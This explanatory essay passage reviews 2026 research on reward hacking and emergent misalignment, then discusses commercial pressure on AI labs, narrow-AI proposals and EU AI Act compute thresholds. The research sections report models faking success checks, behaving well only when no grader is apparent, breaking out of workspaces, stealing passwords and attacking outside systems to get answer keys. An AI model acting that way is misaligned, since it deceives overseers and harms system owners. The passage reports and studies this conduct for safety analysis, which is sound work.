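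Outsiders have had trouble reproducing the main result. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models usually learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One small model averaged 12.8 per cent across six tests, but it scored 65 per cent on a test of whether it would frame a colleague and averaged only about 2 per cent on the other five. Two of the models had already become worse after reading the invented documents, before they had practised any cheating.

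In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) left out the documents and let two large open models discover the tricks themselves. One model replaced a basic system program with a fake that always reported success. Both cheated habitually, yet they scored close to zero on the same six tests, and strict warnings against cheating made no difference. The models weren't immune, since fine-tuning on bad examples did turn both malicious. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that the documents matter because they teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait of a bad character. A commenter on their work added that several earlier attempts to get the effect had failed and were never published, which would make the published results look more alarming than they should.

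*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's follow-up, describes a narrower danger. Anthropic trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments that the company knew were open to cheating. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its workspace, stole passwords and attacked another company's systems to get an answer key, even after noting that those systems seemed real. The version from before this training never attacked anything without permission. When no grader was apparent, the trained model behaved well, and the researchers found no sign that it had goals of preserving itself or sabotaging research.

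Together, these studies give fairly weak support to the claim that cheating on code makes a model malicious in general, and much stronger support to the claim that it can make a model willing to do harm to complete a task. Even the second effect is a serious problem for a company that sells agents, because an agent on a customer's computer nearly always has a task to complete.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, though Qi and colleagues consider cheating in training a plausible contributor. The company also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

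### The pressure to release

More testing delays a release, which costs money for a company that depends on product revenue. OpenAI's revenue stopped growing after one poorly received model, so a laboratory that holds back a good model for three months has reason to worry about losing customers.

Dario Amodei described this strain on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026: "The pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible." He said Anthropic made things harder for itself by doing more safety work than other companies while trying to keep revenue growing tenfold a year. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had asked about programmers' productivity, and Amodei brought up the pressure to argue that his company couldn't risk fooling itself about whether its tools worked. Headlines nonetheless treated the remark as an admission. It shows that he feels the conflict, but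 not whether any safeguards have suffered from it.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, pairs the remark with an earlier one, in which Amodei said that a company on the sidelines would "lose and stop existing". Sharma, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote more bluntly in a letter quoted by Fortune that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The quoted part gives no example, so it is evidence of the mood inside the company more than of its decisions.

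Some critics think the damage began before Anthropic existed. One argued on an online forum that Anthropic's founders sped up the whole industry by building GPT-3 at OpenAI, which showed rivals that larger language models would be profitable, and then started another competitor. The founders reasoned that a careful team in the lead would have time to make its models safe. The critic replied that the lead never lasted, because each advance drew in more companies. This argument depends on how soon someone else would have built such models, which nobody can know. But Anthropic's plan does have a weakness, since any laboratory can believe that it is the careful one.

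Anthropic also hoped its example would push rivals to adopt similar safety policies, and several adopted them. Dubach (2026) notes in *Two Anthropics* that this doesn't prove Anthropic influenced them, because all the companies faced the same regulators.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is better evidence in the company's favour. It restricted access to the model even though many customers would have paid for it. Two months later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic released it then because the safeguards were ready or because commercial pressure kept it from waiting longer.

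### What a product reveals

Supporters of the commercial route argue that customers find faults that laboratories miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of catching the fault, while a product that handles ten million tasks a day will show it about ten times on the first day. A company without a product might not discover the fault until it released a far more capable model.

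Those ten failures also happen to real people. Learning from failures in use is reasonable when a model deletes a file that the customer can restore, and it is how OpenAI learned that a version of GPT-4o was too flattering. But it's a poor way to learn that a model will attack a hospital's network. Some faults are also hard for customers to see, so a model that behaves well except when cheating would earn a reward may satisfy them for months.

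The second argument is that only a laboratory at the frontier can study the most capable models. The research on cheating supports this. Golechha and colleagues had to guess at parts of Anthropic's method because they had neither Claude's weights nor the company's training environments. Qi and colleagues could not have run their experiment in the same form without commercial coding environments. But research inside a laboratory is less independent, because the company that profits from the model also decides what to investigate and publish. A laboratory could remove much of this problem by sharing its environments and weights with a government institute.

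### Staying narrow on purpose

Another way to avoid these risks is not to build a general agent. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. One service might translate, another might design circuits, and others would build and test new services. Together they could do anything a general AI could, but no single system would need broad goals. A person who wanted a bridge would get designs from one service, have others check them, and decide what to build.

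Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and recommends building powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. The same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in it. Coding agents fit neither proposal, because although they are sold for one kind of work, they act by themselves for hours and can operate almost any software.

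The usual objection is that markets reward generality. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, because waiting for a person is slow and agents can learn from what they do. The history of the coding companies mostly supports his argument, since customers used Claude Code for office work and Reflection had to turn to a general model. One large model can also serve many industries, so its owner can spread the cost of training over more customers than a specialist can.

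Drexler's plan is still possible. Xiaomi's use of specialist models in training suggests that dividing labour between models has technical advantages, though the company still combined their skills in one model, presumably because a single model is easier to run and sell. A company that kept its specialists apart would give up some convenience for safety, and its rivals wouldn't have to. Keeping AI narrow therefore probably requires a law or an agreement, at least where general agents are cheaper.

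Even a very narrow system can be dangerous, such as a program that only writes exploits. Bounded services limit what a system might do on its own initiative, which reduces the risk from cheating and misplaced goals much more than the risk from deliberate misuse.

### Where European law draws the line

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from specific uses, and it doesn't require developers to keep their products narrow. The rules on uses depend on what a system is for. Software that ranks job applicants or assesses who should get credit counts as high-risk, whatever model it runs on. Helping programmers fix bugs isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so an ordinary coding assistant is subject to few requirements under this part of the law. If a customer's personnel department uses the same assistant to rank applicants, the stricter rules apply.

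The Act's rules on models depend on what the model can do. A model is general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". A company therefore can't escape the definition by selling a broad model only as a programming tool. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess doesn't qualify, even above that threshold.

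The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Developers of such models must also test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

Reflection's Beam shows where a company that started with code can land. A common estimate of pretraining compute is six operations per active parameter per token:

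6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

Beam's pretraining compute was 33 times the first threshold and a third of the second, above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much chip time as its pretraining. If the chips worked equally efficiently in both stages, the total would be about 9 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, just short of the second threshold. Reflection's larger model will probably cross it.

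A start-up that builds its coding tool on another company's model usually leaves these duties to that company. Under the guidelines, the start-up becomes responsible as a model developer only if it trains the model further with more than a third of the compute used for the original training, and it is then responsible only for its changes.

This division works well for a by-product such as hacking ability, which no list of intended uses for a coding assistant would mention but which a developer might find if it has to test the model itself. Compute is a rough guide to which models need such tests, since a smaller model with better training can be more dangerous than a larger one. The definition also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that sells nothing can therefore do much of the same research without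 falling under the rules that apply to a developer selling a product in Europe.
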